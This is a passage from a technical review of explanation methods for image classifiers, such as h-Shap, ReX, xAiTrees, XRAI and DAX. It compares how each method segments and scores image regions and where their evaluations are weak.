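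Danese and colleagues show this failure in scenes with two and four copies, where the search found only one. They also tested eight trained networks on such scenes. WaFR, h-Shap, RISE and hiding one patch at a time each found between 29% and 70% of the copies. WaFR still had the best average AUROC (0.974 with two copies and 0.942 with four), which is consistent with the regression ranking the missed copies fairly high.

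Having many targets is not a problem in itself. When a classifier averaged the scores of up to 16 targets, the search found at least 95% of them. It also found nearly all of them when the classifier output the lowest score instead, because hiding any one target could then lower the output.

Redundancy is common in tissue slides, where one tumour can be enough for a positive result. On 41 slides with several separate tumours, WaFR's top 5% of patches reached 52% of the tumours on average. The other methods that hide parts of the slide reached 14% to 39%. For a pathologist who needs to see every tumour, 52% is a poor result. One possible remedy is to keep the first copy hidden and search again. In the example, hiding B would then lower the output from 4.8 to 0. This remedy would require another search for each copy.

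### h-Shap: testing combinations of quarters

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) introduced h-Shap, a search that can handle this kind of redundancy. h-Shap divides a region into quarters and runs the classifier on all 16 combinations of visible and hidden quarters, hiding everything outside the region. It then calculates the exact Shapley value of each quarter and divides the quarters whose values are above a threshold.

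If the two copies lie in different quarters, each of those quarters has a Shapley value of half the total, so h-Shap continues into both. When it examines one copy at the next step, the other is hidden and can't mask its effect.

h-Shap assumes, as in multiple-instance learning, that an image is positive if at least one of its parts is positive by itself, as with a slide containing a tumour cell. Under this assumption, a quarter with a value of zero contains nothing relevant, and h-Shap can safely ignore it. Teneggi and colleagues prove that the resulting scores match the Shapley values of individual pixels. h-Shap needs at most $16k\log_4 n$ passes for $k$ relevant pixels out of $n$. Going from a width of 8,192 pixels to 8 takes ten divisions, or 160 passes for a single target.

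h-Shap has trouble with evidence that works only in combination. If the classifier needs to see two parts in different quarters, both quarters score at first. But when h-Shap examines one of them alone, the output is zero for every combination, so it goes no further. WaFR finds both parts, since hiding either one changes the output.

The same thing can happen to a single object that lies across a boundary. Danese and colleagues moved a target in steps towards a point where four squares meet at every level. When the target was centred on that point, WaFR's AUROC was 0.995 and h-Shap's was 0.522, close to chance. WaFR's AUROC was lowest, at 0.900, when the target was a quarter of its width from it. Fixed cuts therefore lower WaFR's AUROC too, but much less than they lower h-Shap's.

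h-Shap also missed copies in the experiment with trained networks, possibly because of its settings. At each level, it kept only regions with scores above the 70th percentile. When two of the four quarters contain nearly equal copies, that threshold can exclude the quarter with the slightly lower score.

### HiPe: overlapping squares

Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, overlap the squares so that an object on the edge of one is usually well inside another. In a 224-pixel image, HiPe (hierarchical perturbation) starts with 49 squares, each 56 pixels wide and overlapping its neighbours by half. HiPe replaces each square with its mean colour and adds any fall in the classifier's output to a map. It then divides the areas where the map exceeds the midpoint between its lowest and highest values.

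A single strong spot raises this midpoint, so HiPe quickly concentrates on it and ignores the rest. When the effects are more even, many areas stay above the threshold and HiPe needs more passes. On 20 whole slides, it needed a median of 88,997 passes, and one slide took 2.4 million. Its AUROC on the ten tumour slides was 0.870, compared with 0.947 for WaFR, but with so few slides the difference was not significant (p = 0.06). On synthetic images 512 pixels wide, HiPe found the target slightly more often than WaFR with the same number of passes. At 8,192 pixels, it found the target in only 3.6% of scenes.

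HiPe hides one square at a time and leaves the rest of the image visible, so it fails on two redundant copies in the same way WaFR does. Overlapping squares don't help unless one of them covers both copies.

Vasu and Long (2019), in *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations*, had already directed later passes to areas that scored well earlier, using a sliding window that shrank each round. They also adjusted the map using features from a separate, pretrained network. How that network grouped parts of an image could therefore affect which areas their method sampled, even if the classifier being explained worked differently.

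### ReX: responsibility and random partitions

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough to keep the predicted class when all other pixels are masked. Finding the exact set is impractical, so the paper's tool, ReX, approximates it. ReX needs only the predicted class for each masked image, not probabilities.

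ReX cuts the image into four random rectangles, tests every combination of them, and gives each rectangle a degree of responsibility for the prediction. The paper defines a rectangle's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient combination that would be insufficient without it. Its description of the algorithm gives a different value, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other rectangles that one must hide before hiding this one changes the class.

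| Evidence | Responsibility by the definition | Responsibility in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| One rectangle is necessary and sufficient | 1 | 1 |
| Two rectangles are both necessary | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Either of two rectangles is sufficient | 1 each | 1/2 each |

In the paper's example, two necessary rectangles get 1/2 each, which matches the definition. Redundant copies both get a positive value under either rule, so ReX can detect evidence that WaFR's search misses.

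ReX next refines the combinations that keep the class. If a combination has two rectangles, ReX cuts one into four smaller rectangles while leaving the other fully visible, and then does the reverse. This solves h-Shap's problem with parts that keep the class only in combination. The process stops when the rectangles contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.

With the default settings, ReX refines only the smallest combination that keeps the class, so if there are two sufficient copies, a single run tends to follow just one. The result also depends on where the first random cuts fall, because a cut through the object can make a whole rectangle look necessary when only a corner of it matters.

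To reduce this dependence, ReX repeats the whole process with 20 random partitions and averages each pixel's responsibility. This should work well against accidents of a single partition, because if the partitions are independent, the standard deviation of a pixel's average is $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 22%, of that in a single run. Different runs can also follow different copies. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, one partition gave a crude map, while ten gave separate peaks on either side of the person. After 100, the strongest peak was around the rear tyre.

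That photograph is the only direct evidence the paper gives for the effect of averaging. A better test would compare pairs of independent runs on many images, first with one partition per run and then with 20. Averaging also can't remove errors that every partition shares. All the cuts are horizontal or vertical, the masking value is always the same, and every run is biased toward small combinations. The average doesn't correspond to any single set of scored regions, so ReX turns it into an explanation by adding pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier returns the original class again.

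For ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, ReX's explanations covered 3.3% of the image on average. When Chockler and colleagues applied the same final step to other methods' maps, the resulting explanations covered 6.5% of the image for LIME and 10.3% for RISE. ReX also had the highest insertion score on this network. On a vision transformer, its explanations were again smaller than LIME's (16.9% against 22.5%), but LIME had the better insertion score, 0.73 against 0.69.

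ReX is designed to find small sufficient sets, so a comparison based on their size favours it. An image that shows 3% of a photograph on a blank background is also very different from the classifier's training data. The set is enough to produce the class with that masking value, but a different value could require different pixels. Averaging over partitions doesn't reduce this dependence, and the comparison used only one masking value per image.

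## xAiTrees: segments built from the model's own signals

WaFR and ReX find segment boundaries by querying the classifier, so every new boundary requires forward passes. The network's internal signals can guide segmentation with less computation. One backward pass gives a gradient for every pixel, and one forward pass produces activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes. A method that uses either to form segments is not model-agnostic. xAiTrees has versions with and without gradients, so its results help show whether access to the network's internals is worthwhile.

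### From a tree to a few regions

In *Reasoning with trees*, Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024) arrange the image in a tree of nested regions, either a binary partition tree, as in Rashid and colleagues' method, or a hierarchical watershed. Building either tree requires a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ. The edge-based version takes this from an existing edge detector, while the model-based version takes it from a pixel attribution map. That map can be the plain gradient (called saliency), input × gradient, integrated gradients, or guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network.

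The method next hides every region above a minimum size, one at a time, and records the absolute change in the class's output, so evidence against the class counts too. An alternative score, CaOC, ranks a set of images by their output for the class and counts how many places the image being explained moves when the region is hidden.

If the smallest regions have at least 500 pixels each, a 224 by 224 image has at most 100 of them, and a binary tree built from them has at most 199 regions in total. Scoring them therefore takes little compute compared with LIME's usual 1,000 passes.

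A region often scores nearly the same as the one around it, so taking the highest-scoring regions would return many versions of the same one. xAiTrees instead looks for separate peaks in the tree. As an invented example, a photograph might show a dog beside a sofa with a ball on it.

| Hidden region | Change in output for "dog" |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 3 |
| Dog | 5 |
| Dog's head | 4 |
| Dog's body | 1.5 |
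| Sofa and ball | 1 |
| Ball | 2 |
| Sofa | 0.5 |

Persistence can be computed by lowering a threshold from 5 and linking regions above it when one directly contains the other. The dog appears first, then its head and the whole image join it. At 2 the ball appears separately, because the region connecting it to the rest scores only 1. At 1 the two groups merge and the ball's peak ends, so its persistence is 2 − 1 = 1. The dog's peak lasts until the end. The method adds up persistence from larger regions to the smaller ones inside them, and displays the regions whose total exceeds a threshold chosen by the user.

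A region below the top of the tree can be a peak only if hiding it changes the output more than hiding the larger region around it. This happens when evidence for and against the class cancels in the larger region, but a masking artefact could also cause it. If a classifier just added up positive contributions, the whole image would be the only peak, and every region would have the same persistence.

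Rodrigues and colleagues add up persistence to avoid highlighting a dog owner's eyes along with the dog's, reasoning that only the dog's eyes should matter to an unbiased model. But if hiding the owner's eyes changes the output, a user looking for bias needs to know.

The edge-based versions need only the model's outputs, including outputs for a set of comparison images when they use CaOC. The model-based versions that Rodrigues and colleagues tested all need gradients, and guided backpropagation also needs access to the layers to change how gradients flow. However, the tree could be built from any pixel map, so using one from RISE would keep the whole method model-agnostic but require more passes through the model.

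### Results on cats and dogs

The scores here come from tests in the 2024 preprint of the method, which was later published in a journal as *Explaining with Trees* (Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2026). The tests used two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet18, on 512 photographs of cats or dogs and on the 10,000 tiny test images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The table gives the percentage of cat and dog photographs whose predicted class changed when the selected regions were hidden (higher is better) and when only those regions were visible (lower is better). All four trees use the ordinary hiding score.

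| Regions | Hidden, VGG-16 | Hidden, ResNet18 | Shown alone, VGG-16 | Shown alone, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 7 | 7 | 16 | 30 |
| Watershed on edges | 31 | 35 | 17 | 23 |
| Watershed on integrated gradients | 43 | 32 | 19 | 42 |
| Binary tree on edges | 51 | 41 | 11 | 19 |
| Binary tree on guided backpropagation | 63 | 55 | 4 | 18 |

The trees' large lead over LIME is hard to interpret because neither test controls for area. A mask covering the whole photograph would do well on both. Hiding the whole photograph gives the network the same blank image each time, so the prediction would change for about half of an evenly split set. Showing the whole photograph never changes the prediction. The edge-based binary tree's 51% on the first test is therefore no better than hiding the entire image.

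Rodrigues and colleagues tried to detect this by dividing the change in output by the number of hidden pixels. For VGG-16, LIME averaged 0.00090 per pixel and the edge-based binary tree averaged 0.00023. Since the tree changed the class far more often, it almost certainly hid a much larger area. The guided-backpropagation tree averaged 0.00086, but the standard deviation was nearly 19 times as large, so a few images with tiny masks probably dominate that average. Mask size alone can't explain its 63%, though, because blanking the whole image should achieve less than that.

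On CIFAR-10, LIME changed the class in 31% of images with VGG-16 and 29% with ResNet18. The guided-backpropagation tree changed it in 49% and 41%, respectively. Grad-CAM reached 47% with ResNet18, but in most cases it hid almost the whole image.

### Finding a planted bias

In a human study, Rodrigues and colleagues trained three ResNet18 networks on small, skewed image sets in which one animal always appeared with a particular cue. For each method and network, they showed 34 volunteers five images with explanations and asked what the highlighted parts had in common. The table gives the percentage of volunteers who named the planted cue and the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs of the affected animal.

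| Planted cue | Accuracy without the bias | LIME | Edges, hiding score | Edges, CaOC | Integrated gradients, CaOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats on cushions | 85 | 6 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| Dogs next to grids | 38 | 6 | 39 | 47 | 27 |
| Cats with people | 81 | 35 | 12 | 36 | 39 |

The grid result is the most convincing because that network missed most ordinary dogs, so it had probably learned to rely on the grids. With edges and CaOC, 47% of volunteers spotted this, compared with 6% with LIME. The other two networks still recognised more than four in five cats without the cue, so a volunteer who answered "the animal" for them may well have been right.

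Edges with CaOC did best among the trees on the first two networks, and it needs no gradients. The paper reports that it had the best results on all three biases, but integrated gradients with CaOC scored slightly higher on the third. One volunteer accounts for about 3 percentage points, so that difference means little.

### Segments from activations

*Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) builds Neuro-Activated Superpixels from activations at several depths of the network. The method stretches each layer's grid to a common size, which gives every pixel a list of activations, and rescales the lists so that layers with many channels don't dominate. The k-means algorithm then groups pixels with similar lists, usually into five groups. Connected pixels in the same group form a superpixel.

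This takes a single forward pass and no gradients, but the user must be able to read the hidden layers. It also doesn't produce scores, so Boubekki and colleagues average an existing attribution map over each superpixel. The explanation therefore requires whatever access to the model that map requires.

The segments are the same for every label, because they reflect what the network represents rather than what it uses for one class. In one photograph from STL-10, a dataset with no human class, the method put a person and a car's wheels in the same superpixel. Boubekki and colleagues take this as a sign that the person isn't relevant to the network. But using ten groups instead of five put her in a separate superpixel, and so did including shallower layers. K-means also starts from random positions, and two runs with the same settings divided this photograph differently. Hiding the person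 would test her relevance more directly.

The method can, however, join things that no colour-based algorithm would. When Boubekki and colleagues sorted the activations of all the training images of birds into ten groups, one group contained heads, tails, eyes, long feathers and, in one photograph, a watermark. The importance of this group depended on the attribution method. On correctly classified images, RISE gave it an average score of 0.535, against 0.458 for the other groups. Integrated gradients scored them almost equally (0.446 and 0.441), and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored it lower than the rest (0.367 and 0.428).

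### Ranking ready-made regions by gradients

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019), an older method, takes its segment boundaries from the image rather than the model. It runs Felzenszwalb's algorithm at six scales, keeps all the overlapping segments, and widens each by 5 pixels to include its edge. It then computes integrated gradients, which requires access to the model's gradients. It uses both a black and a white baseline so that black or white pixels don't automatically score zero.

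Starting from an empty mask $M$, the algorithm repeatedly adds the segment $s$ with the highest gain,

$$g_s = \frac{\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i}{|s \setminus M|},$$

where $A_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. The gain is the average attribution of the pixels that $s$ would add. Suppose a bird's 400-pixel head has a total attribution of 0.20 and the whole 2,000-pixel bird has 0.40. The head has the higher average and goes in first. The bird's remaining 1,600 pixels then compete with an average of 0.000125. The reported experiments actually used a variant that averages over the whole enlarged mask, although a footnote says that the version above can work better.

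Summing attributions over regions makes them more reliable. Kapishnikov and colleagues constructed functions of two pixels whose output is 1 at one point and falls sharply if either pixel changes. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels a score of zero, but the two scores always added up to 1.

They tested the rankings by sharpening a blurred image region by region and plotting the classifier's output against the size of the compressed file. For ResNet-50, the area under this curve was 0.575 for integrated gradients and 0.749 for XRAI. Both methods used the same baselines, so this is fairly direct evidence that grouping pixels helps, although measuring by file size also penalises speckled maps. Grad-CAM did slightly better than XRAI, at 0.760.

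### Keeping enough superpixels to preserve the class

XRAI ranks regions but doesn't determine how many a user needs to see. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) chooses a cut-off with conformal prediction, a way of setting error rates from past examples. The method starts with an attribution map and SLIC superpixels. It keeps each superpixel in which a large enough share of the pixels score at least a threshold $\tau$, and replaces the other superpixels with a baseline.

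For each image $x_i$ in a separate calibration set, it finds the highest threshold that preserves the predicted class:

$$\sigma_i = \sup\bigl\{\tau : \arg\max h(S_i(\tau)) = \arg\max h(x_i)\bigr\}.$$

Here $h$ is the classifier and $S_i(\tau)$ is the image with only the selected superpixels visible. The user chooses an error rate $\varepsilon$, and the method sets a threshold so that about $1-\varepsilon$ of the calibration values are at or above it. It uses this threshold for every new image.

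Under the theorem, the chance of leaving out something needed to preserve the class is at most $\varepsilon$ if the calibration images and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. This error rate is an average over such images, so it could be much higher for one class or one kind of photograph. The guarantee also applies only to the baseline used in calibration.

The printed formula selects a value that is slightly too high. With 99 calibration images and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it selects the 89th-highest value, and a new image's value has an 89% probability of reaching it. Selecting the 90th-highest would give the claimed 90%. The gap shrinks as the calibration set grows.

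A more serious problem is that adding superpixels to a sufficient set can change the class again. A dog's face may be enough for "dog", while the face together with a nearby cat produces "cat". The theorem can guarantee that the displayed region contains a sufficient set, but not that the whole region preserves the prediction. Defining $\sigma_i$ as the highest threshold such that the class is preserved at that threshold and at every lower one would fix this.

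Calibration uses only the model's outputs, so how much access to the model the method needs depends on the attribution map. With KernelSHAP the method is model-agnostic, while saliency, input × gradient and GradientSHAP need gradients. Alkhatib and Lowry tested these four on six image collections, along with FastSHAP, which trains a separate network to predict Shapley values. FastSHAP did best on fidelity and region size, and superpixels worked better than single pixels. Size matters because even random attributions can satisfy the guarantee by showing nearly the whole image.

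### Clean boundaries around wrong attributions

The main objection to drawing segments from an attribution map is circularity, because errors in the map can reappear as clean boundaries. In a raw map, unreliable scores often look like speckle, which is a useful warning. The speckle disappears once a method groups the pixels and gives each group one score.

How much damage this does depends on whether the same signal also supplies the scores.

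| Method | Source of boundaries | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|
| xAiTrees, edge-based | Edge detector | Hiding regions |
| xAiTrees, model-based | Attribution map | Hiding regions |
| Neuro-Activated Superpixels | Activations | Separate attribution map |
| XRAI | Colour, at six scales | Integrated gradients |
| Conformal explainers | SLIC | Attribution map, with a cut-off set from outputs |

In an example from Kapishnikov and colleagues, plain gradients for "cat" outline both a cat and a dog, because changing the dog also changes the probability of "cat". A tree built from that map would have a region for the dog, but xAiTrees would still hide the dog and measure the effect, so a false boundary doesn't automatically produce a high score. A missing boundary is harder to correct, because hiding regions can't isolate evidence that has no region of its own. XRAI draws its boundaries without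 the attribution map but uses the map to score regions, so a wrong attribution can fill a convincing, object-shaped region. The conformal method is partly protected. If the map ranks irrelevant superpixels first, the cut-off has to fall until the real evidence is included, though the irrelevant superpixels stay in the explanation.

The appendix of *Reasoning with trees* gives some evidence of how much the choice of map matters. The table shows the percentage of cat and dog photographs for which hiding the selected regions changed the predicted class, with a minimum region size of 200 pixels.

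| Source of boundaries | Binary tree, VGG-16 | Binary tree, ResNet18 | Watershed, VGG-16 | Watershed, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 51 | 41 | 30 | 34 |
| Saliency | 64 | 39 | 31 | 31 |
| Input × gradient | 27 | 13 | 42 | 30 |
| Integrated gradients | 33 | 17 | 42 | 31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 63 | 55 | 41 | 32 |

All four attribution maps are meant to show what the same network responds to, but their results with a binary tree on ResNet18 range from 13% to 55%. With a watershed, edges did slightly better than any of the four maps. Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that model-based segments are generally more faithful, but this depends heavily on the map, the tree and the network. Differences in area probably explain part of the spread.

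A more direct test is to randomise the network's weights and rebuild the explanation. If the boundaries barely move, they come from the image rather than from what the network has learned. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that XRAI passes this kind of test because integrated gradients does, and they show pixel maps from a digit classifier trained on random labels. But XRAI would draw tidy regions even for a random network, so the test should compare the final explanations.

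Changing the label is another check for methods meant to explain one class. If the boundaries for "cat" and "dog" are the same, the map may be acting as an edge detector. Shared boundaries aren't necessarily wrong, but then only the scores can show what distinguishes the classes. Another useful control is to build the tree from a randomised network's attribution map, with the same tree type, hiding score and displayed area. If this control does as well as the real map, the trained network's signals have added nothing to the boundaries.

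None of these tests checks a particular boundary. To check one, an evaluator could hide a narrow strip just inside it, then a strip of equal area just outside it, and compare how much the output changes, using several baselines. If the boundary separates evidence from background, hiding the inside strip should change the output more. This takes only two forward passes per baseline, but redundant evidence could make both changes close to zero, so the evaluator should repeat the test with other parts of the image hidden.

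## Learning the region and its score together as a mask

xAiTrees and similar methods draw regions in one step and score them in another. A learned mask combines the two. It gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, and an optimiser adjusts all the numbers to improve one objective, such as keeping the classifier's output high while showing as little of the image as possible. The pixels with high values form the region and the values serve as scores, so a boundary can go wherever the objective favours it.

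Learning a mask is difficult without access to the classifier's gradients, because the optimiser has to determine whether to raise or lower each of 50,176 values. A gradient gives all these directions in one backward pass, but a model-agnostic method has to estimate them from the classifier's outputs. A limited literature search of nine queries found no method that optimises segment boundaries and segment scores under one objective using only those outputs, though one may exist.

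Some output-only methods come close to learning the region and its score together. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) chooses the position and size of the window it blanks in the image, but its regions are always windows. In *Reinforcement Explanation Learning* (2021), an agent adds regions to a mask one at a time to make the output for the class as low as possible. The evolutionary search of Chowdhury and Dubey adjusts a number for each of a fixed set of segments and shows those whose number exceeds a threshold.

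### DAX: a student network in place of the classifier

The closest method to joint learning is DAX (distillation aided explanations), which Bhattacharya, Poorjam and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach*. They define the ideal explanation as the mask $M$ that minimises $(f(x) - f(M \odot x))^2$, where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is the image and $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. Minimising this directly would require gradients through the classifier. DAX instead trains a small student network $s$ to imitate the classifier near one image, and uses the student's gradients to learn the mask.

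DAX first makes 6,000 masked copies of the image, $x_1, \dots, x_Q$, and records the classifier's output $y_i$ for each. A student trained by itself would minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\bigl(y_i - s(x_i)\bigr)^2.$$

DAX puts a second small network, $M$, in front of the student. This network takes a masked copy and returns a value for each pixel, and the student receives only the product. The two networks train together on

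$$\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\Bigl[\gamma_i\bigl(y_i - s(x_i \odot M(x_i))\bigr)^2 + \lambda_1\lVert M(x_i)\rVert_1\Bigr] + \lambda_2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The weight $\gamma_i$ is larger for copies closer to the original image. The second term is the sum of the mask values, so it favours small masks. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between the classifier's output distribution and the student's. After training, DAX discards the student and applies the mask network to the intact image to get the explanation.

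Another version of the loss drops the last two terms and uses the complement of the mask. The student should match the classifier on the masked image and fail to match it on the rest of the image. The printed formula adds the squared error on the complement to the loss, which would reward a match on the complement as well, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested DAX on correctly classified photographs from Pascal VOC, using 1,246 for ResNet-101 and 1,321 for a vision transformer (ViT). IoU is given as a percentage.

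| Method | IoU, ResNet-101 | IoU, ViT | Deletion, ResNet-101 | Deletion, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 29.2 | 26.8 | 0.335 | 0.340 |
| RISE | 33.7 | 31.1 | 0.323 | 0.332 |
| DAX, Quickshift, size penalty | 33.3 | 31.4 | 0.318 | 0.326 |
| DAX, Quickshift, complement term | 34.7 | 32.5 | 0.309 | 0.315 |
| DAX, SAM, complement term | 36.9 | 34.1 | 0.298 | 0.302 |

On both IoU and deletion area, the last version beat every other output-only method tested. Grad-CAM++ had a higher IoU on ResNet-101 (39.7) but a poor one on the transformer (10.5). Deletion area is better evidence of fidelity than IoU, and the last version's lead over RISE on that measure is modest.

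In a separate experiment, Bhattacharya and colleagues tested whether training the two networks together helps. They trained a student and then explained it with LIME or RISE.

| Explanation | IoU, ResNet-101 | IoU, ViT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME applied to the student | 29.1 | 26.4 |
| RISE applied to the student | 31.6 | 31.3 |
| Mask network and student trained together | 34.7 | 32.5 |

Joint training did best, but this comparison also replaces LIME or RISE with a mask network. A cleaner test would be to train the student first, freeze it, and then train the same mask network through it. LIME's average IoU is nearly the same for the student as for the real classifier, but this is only weak evidence that the student imitates the classifier well, because quite different maps could have the same average.

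The student's design also affects the explanation, even when the classifier being explained stays the same. Bhattacharya and colleagues tried three student architectures, and on both classifiers the best had an IoU about 2 points higher than the worst. That is as much as DAX gained by switching from Quickshift to SAM.

A test with deliberately incorrect labels is hard to interpret. The mask's IoU with the object should fall when DAX explains a class that isn't in the picture. The paper reports IoUs from 0.25 to 0.35 and labels them as percentages, which would put them far below the roughly 12% expected from a randomly placed mask covering a sixth of the image and an object covering a third. If the values are fractions, the SAM version on the transformer matched the object slightly better with an incorrect label (35%) than with the correct one (34.1%).

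### A boundary inside a segment

DAX's mask can in principle have a boundary anywhere, but its 6,000 training images are made by hiding whole Quickshift or SAM segments. The classifier's outputs on these images therefore contain no information about which part of a segment matters. The example of four pixels in a row had the same problem, since two different partitions fitted LIME's outputs equally well.

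Suppose one segment contains a dog's head and a strip of grass, and the classifier outputs 0.9 for "dog" when the segment is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden. The head and the grass always appear together in the training images, so a student that responds only to the grass fits every output. The mask can then shrink to the grass. This explanation would be wrong, even though it would look more precise than LIME's, which highlights the whole segment.

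The choice between the head and the grass depends on how easily the small student can detect each one and how much mask each one needs. Image appearance and network design therefore determine the boundary inside a segment, and the size penalty may favour the wrong part. So DAX isn't joint learning in the strict sense, even though it trains regions and scores under one loss.

The student's errors are also harder to notice than a linear surrogate's. The loss compares the student's output on $x_i \odot M(x_i)$ with the classifier's output on $x_i$, so DAX never runs the classifier on an image with the learned mask applied. The mask shows which parts of the image the student uses to predict the classifier's output, and the classifier may use different parts. The paper gives training and validation loss curves for one photograph of a strawberry, but the validation images are made from the same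 segments as the training images, so the validation loss could be low even if the student relied on something the classifier doesn't use, such as grass.

One extra forward pass would reveal the error in this example, because the real classifier would output about 0.1 when shown only the grass, while the student would output about 0.9. A method could also add such images to the student's training data as the mask changes. Another remedy would be to hide cells of a grid that shifts randomly for each sample, so that some samples separate the head from the grass. Both remedies need only the classifier's outputs, but they require more forward passes.

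### Estimating the gradient by sampling

*Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (2024) handles the missing gradient with a technique from reinforcement learning instead of a student. It treats a mask as an action and samples it from a distribution that the explainer controls. Masks that earn a high reward then become more likely.

Let $q_j$ be the probability that unit $j$ is visible, $m_j$ be 1 if it is visible and 0 otherwise, and $R(m)$ be the reward for mask $m$. For independent units, the gradient is

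$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial q_j} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[R(m)\,\frac{m_j - q_j}{q_j(1-q_j)}\right] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid m_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid m_j = 0].$$

Computing the middle expression requires only rewards, so the classifier can remain a black box if the reward depends only on its outputs and the mask. If every unit starts with a probability of 1/2 and the reward is the output for the class, the right-hand side is the score that LIME converges to with a very wide kernel.

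The first step of such a method therefore has the same sampling noise as a LIME map with the same units. If the units were single pixels, the noise would be overwhelming, and each later step needs new samples. Training one explainer on many images would spread the sampling across them, but the explainer could learn what is usually important and miss what is unusual about a particular image.

### Masks trained through the classifier

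Most methods that learn a mask use the classifier's own gradients, so they don't need a student. The table lists what the main methods require. The last column gives the units each method hides during training, because those units limit what the training signal can locate.

| Method | Training | Access to the classifier | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAX | Once per image | Outputs | Quickshift or SAM segments |
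| Explainer (2022) | Once per classifier | Gradients, training images and labels | Pixels |
| AHA (2026) | Once per classifier | Gradients and representative images | Cells of randomly placed grids |
| SEAMS (2026) | Once per image | Gradients | Pixels |

In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) train a network called the Explainer that returns a mask for every class in one forward pass. They call the classifier a "black box", but training the Explainer requires backpropagating gradients through it.

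The loss has four parts. The first penalises incorrect labels when the classifier receives only the masked image. The second penalises departures from uniform outputs when it receives the complement. The third penalises large masks and sets a minimum and maximum area for the mask of each class present. The fourth penalises rough masks.

The masks differ strongly between classes. On full test images containing cats, VGG-16's output for "cat" averaged 72.8%. The table gives the output after masking.

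| Source of the mask | "Cat" mask applied | "Dog" mask applied |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 60.6 | 6.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 43.7 | 9.0 |
| RISE | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Same network, loss from an earlier method | 72.6 | 59.2 |

Part of the Explainer's success may come from nearly empty masks. Training penalises the area of masks for classes that aren't in the labels, and an almost black image wouldn't produce a high output for "cat".

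This use of labels would be a serious problem for anyone auditing errors. Suppose a classifier predicts "wolf" for a husky in the snow. The correct label is "husky", so training on such images rewards an empty mask for "wolf", although the user wants to know what led to that prediction. Stalder and colleagues note that the classifier's predictions could replace the labels, and that this might suit a classifier with many false positives. They kept the labels because the classifiers they explained made few such errors on the training images.

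The Explainer can still reveal shortcuts that appear throughout a dataset. For example, its masks for "train" included the tracks, which the other methods in the comparison also highlighted.

*Learning to rank regions*

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) trains an explainer called AHA directly on the deletion and insertion areas. Sorting the scores has no useful gradient, so AHA uses a soft ranking in which each region belongs partly to several ranks. For each training image, it averages the scores within each cell of a grid, ranks the cells softly, and hides or restores them in 16 steps. Gradients then pass through the classifier and the soft ranking to the explainer.

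Ranking grid cells instead of single pixels prevents the explainer from finding fine patterns that happen to disrupt the classifier. The grid changes size and position at random, with 7 to 28 cells on each side, so a boundary that falls inside a cell of one grid can lie between cells in another. DAX doesn't vary its segments in this way.

On 50,000 ImageNet photographs and a ViT-B/16 classifier, AHA had a deletion area of 0.138 and an insertion area of 0.611, averaged over three baselines. TIS, a method that removes patches from the transformer's input, had areas of 0.142 and 0.638. AHA took 0.016 seconds per image, compared with 1.17 for TIS. Three extra training steps on each test image improved AHA's areas to 0.122 and 0.649 and raised its time to 0.55 seconds per image.

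AHA trains on the same two measures, so it should score well on them. On a test that multiplies the image by the map and measures the drop in confidence, TIS still did slightly better than the refined AHA (11.2% against 12.5%).

AHA's explainer builds its maps from the features of DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network that AHA leaves unchanged. The smallest grid cells are 8 pixels wide, so some of the detail in the maps' sharp outlines may come from DINOv3's representation of objects rather than from anything the classifier uses. Running AHA on a classifier with randomised weights would help separate the two sources.

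*Preserving the output*

In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues present SEAMS, which optimises a new mask for each image without an explainer network. They call it model-agnostic because it works with different architectures, but it needs the classifier's gradients, so it would not work through an interface that returns only outputs.

SEAMS keeps a budget $\alpha$, roughly the share of the image that the mask can show, and minimises

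$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde{x})) - g(x)\rVert^2\bigr] + 2\alpha.$$

Here $g$ is the output to preserve, $\tilde{x}$ is the image with everything outside the mask replaced, and $\mathcal{A}$ is a random crop, rotation or change of colour. The budget is also a variable, so SEAMS determines the region's size as well as its position. A user can preserve a class probability or one of the network's internal representations.

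Trędowicz and colleagues tested the masks by keeping the top 10% of pixels and estimating the rest from their neighbours, as ROAD does. With the SEAMS masks, ViT-B/16 gave the correct class an average probability of 74.2%, compared with 56.4% with the next best method. SEAMS ranked only fourth of ten methods when the top pixels were removed first. This makes sense because SEAMS is designed to find a sufficient region, and other evidence can remain after that region is removed. For example, in a photograph of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to highlight only one or a few of them.

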